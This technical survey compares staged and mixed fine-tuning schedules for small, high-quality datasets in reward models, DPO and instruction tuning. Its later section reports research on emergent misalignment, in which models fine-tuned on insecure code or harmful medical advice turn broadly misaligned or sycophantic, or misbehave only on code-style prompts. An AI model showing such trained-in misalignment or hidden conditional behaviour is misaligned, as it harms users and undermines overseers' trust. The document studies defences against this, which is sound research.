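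They also trained the base version of the model on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up only 0.035% of a large public web archive. Replaying general web text during this training improved accuracy on a Basque common-sense reasoning test by up to 2%, and a range of replay shares worked.

These gains are modest, and the comparison is less controlled than it was for the small models, where lengthening the second stage shortened the first. Here the first stage was already over, so replay added training steps. But the extra steps used data unrelated to the task, so longer training alone is not an obvious explanation for the improvement.

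### The small set's share of the second stage

In these experiments, the best second stage was usually a mixture in which the small set had far more than its natural share. Romanian went from 1.5% of all the data to 50% of the second stage. Kotha and Liang's target data went from 0.1% to at least 12.5%, since they replayed at most 87.5% generic data. Putting the small set last is therefore compatible with upweighting it in a mixture, and a staged schedule with replay does both.

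A developer with 5,000 preference examples and 995,000 generic ones could run a second stage that makes four passes over the preference examples at a mixing ratio of $r = 25\%$. The stage would use 20,000 preference examples and 60,000 generic ones, which is 400 steps in batches of 200. The preference examples alone would take 100 steps. Replay multiplies the length of the second stage by $1/r$, but the 300 steps it adds here are few compared with the nearly 5,000 in the first stage.

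Four passes may be too few for overfitting to matter. If so, the main reason for replay is to prevent forgetting, and the 1% replay that often sufficed for Bethune and colleagues would be a starting point that takes less compute. But they trained models to predict ordinary text at a constant learning rate, so the right amount for preference data could be quite different.

Replay can also do harm if the datasets conflict. For example, if the generic answers are long and the preferred ones short, replay brings back the long answers that the second stage is meant to remove. In the one-parameter example with equal curvatures, 50% replay would stop the model halfway between $A$ and $B$. French and Romanian data don't conflict as long as the input indicates which language to produce, and mathematics is unlikely to conflict with web text.

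A developer can reduce this problem by choosing what to replay. The generic data only has to preserve general skills, so the developer can leave out examples that show the unwanted behaviour. The data may not need to resemble the target task either. In the web navigation test, general instruction data worked better as replay than demonstrations from another web navigation dataset.

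## Reward models: human labels after, or among, cheaper labels

Reward models are a closer test of the argument than translation or web text, because the small and large datasets can both consist of preference pairs and use the same Bradley–Terry loss. The small set has labels from people, while the large set's labels come from forum votes, other models or public collections of uneven quality. Several developers train on the human labels last, but there is little published evidence that this order works better than mixing the two sets.

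### Forum votes first, human labels second

The two-stage recipe goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an Anthropic paper that calls the first stage preference-model pretraining. One of its experiments suggests that the first stage works better when its data resembles the data that follows. The researchers replaced the worse post in each pair of Reddit posts with text from a 3-billion-parameter model. Pretraining on the modified pairs transferred better to two tests that contain model-written text than pretraining on the original pairs did. Results were mixed on ethics tests, which contain no model-written text.

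01.AI used the same order for its reward model, according to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). For the first stage, it trained a separate reward model on each of several public preference sets and kept only the sets whose models scored well on its internal tests. For the second stage, people used several criteria to rate answers from the company's own partly trained models. 01.AI paired the best and worst answers to each prompt and dropped pairs whose scores were too close. The description of the reward model gives no result for training on both stages' data at once.

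Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied the first stage on a much larger scale. They note that the Anthropic team had only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested its models on data similar to the training data. Wang and Lin's team collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. After one epoch on these pairs, they fine-tuned models on three other preference sets and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same sets without the Stack Exchange stage. The table gives average accuracy over 18 reward-model tests.

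| Model size | Second-stage set | Without forum stage | With forum stage | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 75.8% | 78.5% | 2.6 |
| 7 billion | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 76.7% | 77.8% | 1.2 |
| 7 billion | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 78.6% | 79.9% | 1.3 |
| 72 billion | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 78.0% | 81.3% | 3.3 |
| 72 billion | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 79.6% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
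| 72 billion | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 82.0% | 82.3% | 0.3 |

The forum stage helped most when the second set was small. A 7-billion-parameter model that went through the forum stage and was then fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs did about as well as one that skipped the stage and was fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs. But the three sets differ in more than size. Trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2, while a language model labelled UltraFeedback, so careful human labels could account for some of the larger gain on HelpSteer2.

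These results show that cheap pairs are worth using. They provide little evidence about the best training order, because the experiments compared training on the forum pairs first with leaving them out.

The forum stage is itself a single mixed run, and Wang and colleagues tracked how well the model learned a minority pattern during it. In most Stack Exchange pairs, the longer answer wins. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of those pairs correctly, but only 57% of the pairs in which the shorter answer wins. Accuracy on the minority then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs seen, while accuracy on the majority stayed about the same. The common pattern therefore delayed learning of the rarer one for a long time but did not prevent it. The delay would presumably be much longer for a minority of 0.5%.

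### Cohere's recipe

The most detailed account of a two-stage reward model comes from Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 4 million, "lower quality" | about 350,000, high quality |
| Source of labels | a group of reward models | strength of human preferences, groups of models, or fixed values for the most trusted pairs |
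| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.000003 |
| Steps for one pass, at one pair per batch item | about 3,900 | about 21,900 |

(Cohere packs several pairs into each batch item to save computation, so the real numbers of steps are lower.)

The labels are probabilities, not simple verdicts. If the target probability is $q$ and the model scores the first answer $\Delta$ points above the second, the loss is

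$$-q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Cohere gives its most trusted pairs a target of 0.999, which asks for a lead of 6.9 points, and trusted ties a target of 0.5, which asks for equal scores. A weak human preference asks for a small lead. An ordinary Bradley–Terry label has $q = 1$ and always rewards a larger lead.

Cohere says it uses two stages because reward models memorise their data, so performance collapses on a second pass. Wang and colleagues trained for at least two epochs in their second stage, but kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Memorisation is a good reason to avoid repeating pairs, but it doesn't by itself explain the order, since a single mixed run could also use every pair once.

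But memorisation does rule out upweighting the good pairs in a mixture by repeating them. The second stage gives them more weight without repetition. Its peak learning rate is about 13 times lower than the first stage's, but its batches are 64 times smaller, so each pair counts for a larger part of each step. With plain gradient descent and similarly shaped learning rate schedules, each high-quality pair would have about 4.8 times the influence of a low-quality one. These pairs make up 8% of the data, so giving them the same weight in a mixed run would require a mixing ratio $r$ of about 30%. This comparison is rougher with Adam.

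The final reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Cohere's account of the recipe gives no score for a model trained on both kinds of labels at once, or for this model after the first stage alone. The account is evidence that a capable team chose this order, and perhaps that it works well enough, but it doesn't show that a mixture would have done worse.

### What could make the human labels work better last

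If the recipe does beat an ordinary mixture, the reason may be that a mixture contains too few human labels, or that the cheap labels are systematically wrong and the final stage corrects them. The final stage's low learning rate could also have improved the model whatever data it used.

The number of human labels and the errors in the cheap ones are connected. Suppose that when people compare a short answer with a long one, they prefer the short one 80% of the time, while the cheap labels favour it only 30% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns the average:

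$$P(\text{short preferred}) = 0.8\,r + 0.3\,(1-r)$$

At $r = 8\%$ this is 34%, so the model gives long answers higher scores. It ranks short answers higher only when $r$ is above 40%.

Now suppose the cheap labels are just noisy, and favour the short answer 65% of the time. The pooled figure at $r = 8\%$ is 66%, and the model ranks the answers as people do. The gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.67, which matters little if the developer only wants to pick the better answer. With enough data, a low share of human labels therefore reverses a ranking only where most cheap labels favour the wrong answer. A low share can also matter where the cheap set has no similar pairs, since the model then depends on a few human examples.

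Training on the human labels last would fix a systematic error, as would raising $r$ or correcting the cheap labels. Under Li and Zou's theorem for regression with conflicting labelling rules, training on the real data last is likewise better than mixing at a fixed ratio. Telling these remedies apart would take different experiments, and the published ones each vary several things at once.

### A ten-point gap in a remote-sensing model

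The largest reported advantage for staging comes from Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score text about satellite and aerial images. On new pairs, the model chose the preferred text 82.09% of the time after joint training and 92.97% after staged training.

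Both runs began with text-only preference pairs, which prepared a newly added scoring layer. After that they differed in several ways:

| | Joint run | Staged run |
|---|---|---|
| Data | caption and instruction pairs together | about 72,000 caption pairs, then about 59,000 instruction pairs |
| Parts trained | image and language parts together | image part and scoring layer on captions, then the whole model |
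| Extra data | none mentioned | RLHF-V, another preference set, in the last stage |

The staged run therefore changed both the order of the data and which parameters were trainable. Freezing the language part while the image part adapts to a new kind of picture could help by itself.

Dilution is an unlikely explanation, because neither dataset was scarce. Human judgement doesn't explain the difference either, because models chose most of the preferred texts in both datasets, although human experts agreed with 92.6% of the caption judgements in a sample.

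Another result from the same experiment suggests that the joint recipe had a problem unrelated to mixing. When Muhtar and colleagues left out the instruction pairs, the joint recipe trained only on caption pairs after the text-only start. It ranked just 60.17% of new caption pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The staged run reached 92.91% on the same test, even though captions weren't its last stage. The joint recipe is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether captions and instructions should be mixed.

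### When twelve million extra pairs add nothing

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, offer better evidence on label errors. They first trained a reward model on a seed set of about 80,000 good pairs. When they added 12 million public preference pairs without curating them, the resulting model did no better than the seed model.

The quality of the added labels is a more likely explanation for this than dilution, even though 80,000 pairs are only 0.5% of the 16 million that the team had collected at the time. When the team removed or corrected doubtful labels first, scores kept rising as the data grew, and rose most when the largest batch arrived. These curated additions also vastly outnumbered the seed set, so they should have done harm too if dilution were the main problem.

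In the curation process, people carefully checked a modest number of pairs. Language models then labelled each new pair, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In a test of one round, filtering by language models without human guidance raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points.

The benefit of human labels depended heavily on how carefully annotators checked the answers. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the seed model's score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. Giving annotators notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points. A full protocol, in which annotators also used search engines and had a model run any code, increased it to 3.2. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from better checking than from a different training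 schedule.

Many of the discarded labels were also reversed. The team discarded 14 million of the 40 million pairs in its final collection. When it swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs and added them back, the average score of its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Liu and colleagues trained their main models on the 26 million curated pairs together, instead of saving the human-checked ones for the end. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.4% on RewardBench, above Cohere's 92.7%. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which schedule is better. Still, a reward model evidently doesn't need a final stage of human labels to do well, at least if human judgement has already shaped the rest of its data.

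### Mixing human and model-made pairs for the language model itself

Developers who use DPO face the same choice when they train the language model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and model-made preference pairs at equal cost. They estimated that a human pair costs $1.30, while a model-made pair costs about one cent for general helpfulness or two cents for summarisation. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, and another model judged their answers against reference answers.

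Model-made pairs did much better than human pairs on small budgets. A few hundred dollars' worth brought most of the available improvement, after which scores levelled off or fell. Human pairs from HelpSteer3 did better than the best model-made set only at $13,000, and for just two of the three models. On summarisation, human pairs did not match model-made pairs at any budget.

The team then split $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human pairs. The mixture nearly always did worse than the better source alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarisation, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while human pairs alone won 59% and the best model-made set won 72%.

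Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a mixture may dilute whichever source is better. In this example, that would mean human pairs diluting the model-made ones. The human share of pairs was also far from small:

| Share of money spent on human pairs | Human share of pairs, helpfulness | Human share of pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 22% |
| 99% | 44% | 60% |

Llama scored lower on the mixture than on either source alone (59% and 72%), so simple averaging can't fully explain the result. Perhaps Llama learned incompatible styles of summary from the two sources. The comparison also slightly favors the model-made pairs, because it uses their best result from several budgets, with only two runs per configuration.

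This comparison didn't include staging, but another of its results suggests a risk. Before any training, Qwen 2.5 7B won 41% of summarisation comparisons. Training on 230 human pairs cut this to 20%, and the win rate took about 6,000 pairs to recover. A short final stage on a few hundred human pairs could similarly damage a skill the model already has, though the damage might be smaller if the model has just been trained on similar pairs in a first stage.

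The source of the human labels also mattered. Training on pairs based on Reddit scores left all three models less helpful than before. Wang and colleagues also found Reddit to be a weaker source of reward model data than Stack Exchange. Forum data may be safer in a first stage, where later labels can correct it, than as the only preference data for a language model.

### Correcting the cheap labels instead of the order

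Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, come closest to separating label error from a shortage of human labels. They studied image-generation models, so the results may not carry over fully to text. In their main experiment, people labelled 1,250 pairs of images and a vision-language model labelled another 3,750.

In the mixed runs, half the examples in every batch had human labels, whatever the sizes of the human-labelled and cheaper-labelled sets. Any remaining harm from mixing must therefore have a cause other than a shortage of human labels in training.

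Their method, DeDPO, measures how wrong the cheap labels are on the pairs that people have also labelled, and corrects for it. Let $z$ be the human label for a pair (1 if people prefer the first image, 0 if they prefer the second) and $\hat z$ the model's label. The loss is

$$\underbrace{\text{average of } \ell(\hat z)}_{\text{all pairs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{average of } \big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]}_{\text{human-labelled pairs}}$$

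where $\ell$ is the usual DPO loss for a given label. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the errors in $\hat z$ cancel on average, and the loss has the same expected value as if people had labelled everything. This is true however poor the cheap labels are, although poor labels can make the estimate noisier.

Because the loss is linear in the label, the correction only changes the target for each human-labelled pair. With half-and-half batches, the new target is $2z - \hat z$, where $z$ is the human label and $\hat z$ is the model's label. If the two agree, the target stays the same. If people prefer the first image and the labelling model chose the second, the target is 2 instead of 1, which makes the gradient at the start of training three times as large as an ordinary label's. The gradient also never falls to zero as the reward model becomes confident, as it would with an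 ordinary label, so a mistaken human label could do lasting harm.

The table shows results on one dataset for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The scores come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, and vary by less than 0.02 between runs.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
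| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, plain mixture | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding model labels in a plain mixture made almost no difference. With the correction, the same labels worked about as well as human labels in their place. When human judges had a preference, they chose the corrected model's images over the plain mixture's only 54% of the time.

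The labelling model agreed with people on 83% of these pairs. On a second dataset, where they agreed on 93%, DeDPO's advantage over the plain mixture was much smaller, as we would expect if systematic error is the problem. The team also flipped labels at random. Even when half of the cheap labels were wrong, the correction raised the score by only 0.09, compared with 0.20 when the errors were the labelling model's own, which were more systematic.

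Pham and colleagues also varied the number of human labels, from 100 to 1,250 out of 5,000 pairs. DeDPO did better than the plain mixture at every point, and its lead grew with more human labels, presumably because they give a better estimate of the error. DeDPO also held up better with 1,250 human labels and up to 98,800 model labels, where the human share fell to about 1%. But both methods eventually got worse as the pool grew, and so did a run that used only human labels. The team added the most promising pairs first, so the later ones were probably less useful whoever labelled them.

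When human labels make up half of every batch, a small set of them is repeated many times. Over 1,000 steps with batches of 128, the model trains on each human-labelled pair about 51 times if there are 1,250 pairs, and 640 times if there are 100. Image generators get fresh random noise each time a pair is reused, which may keep them from memorising it. Cohere's experience suggests that so many passes would harm a reward model for text.

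### The effect of a gentler final stage

There is less evidence about the learning rate. In the WorldPM comparisons, both models in each pair went through the same kind of second stage, so a low learning rate at the end can't explain the benefit of the forum data. Liu and colleagues used a falling learning rate with batches of 256 in early experiments and a constant rate with batches of 10,240 in their final runs, and saw no change in final performance. This suggests that a reward model doesn't always need a low learning rate at the end, although very large batches also average out noise and could have compensated for keeping the rate constant.

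Cohere's second stage lowers the learning rate but also shrinks the batches, which makes each step noisier. It isn't obvious that this combination would help without better data. A developer could test this by comparing Cohere's recipe with a few variants on new human labels.

| Variant | What it would show if it matched the two-stage recipe |
|---|---|
| All pairs shuffled together, with the same changes in batch size and learning rate | The order of the data doesn't matter |
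| A mixture with human pairs upweighted to about 30% | The human labels needed more weight, not a later place |
| The two-stage recipe with cheap labels on the final 350,000 pairs | The better labels don't matter, only the prompts, answers or training settings |
| A plain mixture with corrected cheap labels | Systematic error was the main problem |

The first variant is the cheapest to add to an existing project, because it needs no new labels and no new settings.

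## A few hundred alignment examples in a harmful-advice dataset

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount how a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

A developer might try to prevent this by mixing a few hundred examples of good behaviour into the training data. *Selective Generalization*, a July 2025 blog post by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared mixing with other ways of using the same kind of examples. Plain mixing didn't help, and some of the alternatives did. So mixing underused the small set, but none of the methods that helped used it in a separate final stage.

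### Bad medical advice and good behaviour elsewhere

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice. They wanted it to give bad advice on medical questions but behave well everywhere else. This goal stands in for more realistic ones. For instance, a model that manages workers might benefit from modest power-seeking in that role but not in others.

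The experiment used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers, 221 of them distinct, to protect the model's general behaviour. Qwen3-8B already behaved well before the experiment, so mixing in these examples was a form of replay, meant to stop the model from forgetting its earlier alignment training.

Another model, GPT-4.1 nano, rated answers from 0 to 100. The original Qwen model never scored below 80, so the team counted any lower answer as misaligned. They then calculated two scores:

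- task performance, the share of answers to medical questions that were misaligned
- general alignment, the share of answers to broad, non-medical questions that were aligned

A perfect method would score high on both.

### Seven methods

Several of the methods use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mixed training, with or without upweighting | Trains on the alignment answers alongside the task data |
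| Divergence penalty | Penalises changes in the model's predictions on the alignment examples |
| Representation constraint | Penalises changes in the model's internal activations on those examples |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient |
| DPO | Adds a DPO loss on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers |
| Safe LoRA | Restricts the update using the difference in weights between a base model and its aligned version |
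| O-LoRA | Trains separate added parameters on each dataset and discourages overlap between them |

Write $T$ for the task data and $A$ for the alignment examples. The upweighted loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(T) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(A)$$

where a larger $\lambda$ has the same effect as a higher mixing ratio. The divergence penalty replaces the second term:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(T) + \beta\; \underset{x \in A}{\text{average}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

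Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. If the original model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training changes these to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.51. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is zero.

The penalty therefore has no effect until the medical data changes how the model responds to the alignment prompts. SFT on the alignment answers pushes the model towards their exact wording from the first step, even where the model already behaves well. The penalty also provides more training signal per example, because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, while SFT has only one target token.

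Gradient projection is stricter. If $g_T$ and $g_A$ are the gradients on the two datasets, the optimiser receives

$$g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_A}{\|g_A\|^2}\, g_A$$

With plain gradient descent, a small step in this direction leaves the alignment loss almost unchanged.

### Which methods preserved general alignment

Mixing in the HHH examples slightly lowered general alignment. Upweighting them raised it, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The divergence penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between alignment and task learning, and training longer with the penalty improved its trade-off further. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the team left it out of their plots. Results varied little between runs. Other researchers had independently found the penalty more effective than mixing on the same medical data, according to the post.

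This supports the claim that a mixture can underuse a small alignment set, though dilution may not be the reason. Azarbal and colleagues think the model overfitted, learning the HHH examples without becoming better behaved in other situations.

A toy task illustrates this. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model first learned to assign colours to points, following a rule that depended on a trigger word. The words came from seven categories, such as foods and positive emotions. The team then reversed the colours for nine positive-emotion words, with 20 points each, and accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. When they added 20 examples with a single word from another category, making up 10% of the data, the model got that word right but usually failed to generalise to the rest of its category.

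Using five words from one category worked better and sometimes improved accuracy in other categories. It also raised the added examples' share to 36%, so variety may not explain all of the gain. Similarly, in the medical experiment, mixing in a more varied set of safety examples worked better than mixing in the HHH set.

The divergence penalty only keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour and never uses the alignment answers as targets. That is enough when the model already behaves as the developer wants. If the small set describes a new preference, such as shorter answers, the penalty can't train the model to follow it and might even make it harder to learn. The representation constraint and gradient projection have the same limitation, while DPO and upweighting can train new behaviour.

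### A model that learned to agree

The second experiment involved sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked whether it was right. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 156 and 144 is 12, and the assistant replies "Excellent work!" and checks the steps.

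The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even to questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The behavior spread to other kinds of mathematics and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice. The team's alignment data consisted of examples in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city.

Gradient projection gave the best trade-off here, and the divergence penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. But with only six training runs per method, the uncertainty was large. The topic of the alignment data also mattered, because only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. A small preference set may therefore have little effect on subjects far from those it covers, however much weight it gets.

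### Were the alignment examples any good?

One commenter on the post was surprised by the large gap between mixing and the divergence penalty. The commenter argued that if the original model had written the alignment answers, the penalty would amount to raising their share of the mixture. The commenter also couldn't see how HHH data could make a model less aligned, and suggested training on that data alone to check for a problem.

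The first point is nearly exact. If the answers $y$ come from the original model, the average SFT loss on a prompt $x$ is

$$\underset{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}{\text{average}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_{\text{ref}})$ doesn't depend on the new model, so training on these answers minimises a divergence from the original model. The team's penalty uses the reverse divergence, but the two are almost equal while the models are close.

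One of the post's authors replied that the answers hadn't come from the model, which probably explained the gap. Mixed training taught the model the particular patterns of the HHH dataset, while the penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour. The author also conceded that some of the preferred answers in this preference dataset were better than the rejected ones but not well aligned. SFT trains the model to copy such answers, while DPO only trains it to favour them over the rejected ones, which may partly explain why DPO did well. The author agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with answers written by the original model.

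### Later tests of mixing

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), with more encouraging results for mixing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 5,400 examples of harmful medical advice and added harmless examples from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset that covers many subjects. The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned or incoherent, from one run of each method.

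| Training data or method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice alone | 19.75 | 51.73 | 11.21 |
| Plus 1% harmless examples | 12.67 | 51.57 | 12.42 |
| Plus 5% harmless examples | 4.42 | 52.00 | 13.33 |
| Plus 50% harmless examples | 0.52 | 50.80 | 29.57 |
| Plus 5%, answers written by the original model | 4.50 | 54.03 | 9.17 |
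| Plus 5%, selected examples | 1.48 | 52.35 | 10.62 |
| Divergence penalty on the harmful data | 1.58 | 35.77 | 0.54 |

Adding 5%, or about 270 examples, removed most of the general misalignment without harming the medical task, and the HHH set is close to that size. Answers written by the original model made the output more coherent but no better aligned. Who wrote the answers therefore seems to matter less than the reader's objection suggests, and the quality and variety of the HHH set look like a more likely problem.

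Scoring could also explain part of the difference. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. An answer rated 60 for alignment would pass their test but fail the one Azarbal and colleagues used.

The model still learned the medical task when 50% of the data was harmless, but upweighting the HHH set had a downside. The 50% mix contained about 2,700 separate harmless examples, while upweighting increases the influence of the same few hundred. The downside may therefore come from overfitting to a narrow set rather than from the higher mixing ratio.

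Choosing better examples helped as much as adding more. To select them, the team compared the loss of the aligned model with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned ones, and gave each candidate the score

$$\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that the aligned model finds natural and the misaligned models don't. They removed refusals, which scored high but made the model less coherent. At the same 5%, selection cut general misalignment from 4.42% to 1.48%.

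This study doesn't replicate the divergence-penalty result, because it applied the penalty to the harmful examples instead of a separate alignment set. The penalty then directly opposes the task, which explains why medical misalignment fell to 35.77%. In another test, the model had to learn arithmetic with the plus and times signs swapped. It reached 30% accuracy with ordinary SFT and 28.5% with 5% harmless data, but 0% with the penalty. A penalty on separate alignment prompts should interfere less. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty.

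Mixing doesn't always work this well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding ordinary chat data to fine-tuning data containing harmful advice on medicine, finance or sport changed alignment only slightly.

### Adding a final alignment stage

Azarbal and colleagues wanted to prevent misalignment rather than repair it afterwards, so they did not test a separate final stage on the alignment examples. Their results can't show whether 300 HHH examples would have worked better at the end of training than in the mixture.

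Two other papers tested a final training stage after training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead of secure code, the figure was 0.5%.

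In the same paper, a mixture of 75% insecure and 25% secure code still produced mild misalignment, even though it contained 1,500 secure examples, about ten times as many as the final stage used. So a small set can apparently have far more effect at the end of training than a larger one mixed in. But finishing on secure code also undid more of the original training than finishing on health advice did, because the model wrote less insecure code afterward. This would count as forgetting if writing insecure code were a skill worth keeping.

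Dubiński and colleagues give the closest comparison of mixing and staging. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and on HHH conversations with answers written by GPT-4.1, either mixed together or one after the other. They then asked general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data.

| Schedule | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, coding-style prompt |
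|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 HHH examples | about 0.1% | 0.41% |

On ordinary prompts, mixing worked almost perfectly even when only a tenth of the data was HHH. But the mixed models behaved badly on anything that looked like code. They could tell the two datasets apart by their prompts, so they learned to behave well in conversation without unlearning the bad behaviour in code. If the HHH data is instead used alone in a final stage, there is no insecure code to reinforce the bad behaviour.

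This is good evidence for staging, but the alignment set was larger than the harmful one. Final stages of 100 and 1,000 examples removed less of the misalignment. The team judged the final stage by answers to general questions, so the results don't show how much of the coding task the model kept.

A final stage on poor data may achieve little. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tried to realign a Llama 3.1 model with hh-rlhf, a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. The model's score for unsafe behaviour fell only from 0.74 to 0.63. The best results came from training on the original harmful dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

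Quick realignment can also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few aligned examples erased misalignment almost at once, but this depended partly on surface features of the data. After the researchers evened these out, the models could alternate between misaligned and realigned as training continued.

A developer may not need alignment examples if the harmful effect appears late in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

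## Instruction tuning in one run or in phases

Instruction tuning is SFT on prompts with good answers, usually from several sources that teach different skills. All the sources use the same loss and none is meant to be harmful, so instruction tuning is a simpler test of schedules than the harmful-advice experiments. The results seem to depend more on whether the sources conflict than on whether one is small.

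### Four schedules for mathematics, code and chat

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, made an early comparison. They had 110,142 solutions to school mathematics problems, 20,022 coding instructions with answers, and 86,060 general conversations between users and chatbots such as ChatGPT. They fine-tuned LLaMA models, Meta's open models of the time, in four ways:

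- all three datasets together in one run
- code, then mathematics, then chat
- code and mathematics together, then chat
- Dual-stage Mixed Fine-tuning (DMT), which also trains on code and mathematics first, but keeps a small part of both in the chat stage

DMT is therefore staged training with replay. The table gives the percentage of mathematics and coding problems solved, and a chat score out of 10 from GPT-4. Each score in the first row comes from a model trained only on the dataset matching that test.

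| Schedule | Maths, 7B | Code, 7B | Chat, 7B | Maths, 33B | Code, 33B | Chat, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching dataset alone | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| All together | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| One after another | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and maths, then chat | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| DMT | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

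The single mixed run kept nearly all of the mathematics performance but did worse on code and chat than training on each alone. Training on chat last usually gave a better chat score than the mixed run, but the model's mathematics accuracy was 9 to 16 percentage points lower. When Dong and colleagues put code last instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's chat score fell to about 3.7.

DMT prevented much of this forgetting by replaying only 430 mathematics examples and 78 coding examples, about 0.6% of its second-stage data. At 7 billion parameters, this recovered about 60% of the mathematics performance lost by finishing on chat alone, and at 33 billion it recovered nearly all of it. With a quarter of the code and mathematics data replayed instead, the smaller model solved 48.4% of mathematics problems, but its chat score fell to 5.69, slightly below that of the mixed run.

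At 33 billion parameters, DMT clearly looks like the best of the four schedules. But this isn't evidence that a small dataset needs its own final stage, because chat made up 40% of the data. Code was the smallest set, at 9%. Code results were better under DMT than in the mixed run at both model sizes in the table, even though code came in the first stage.

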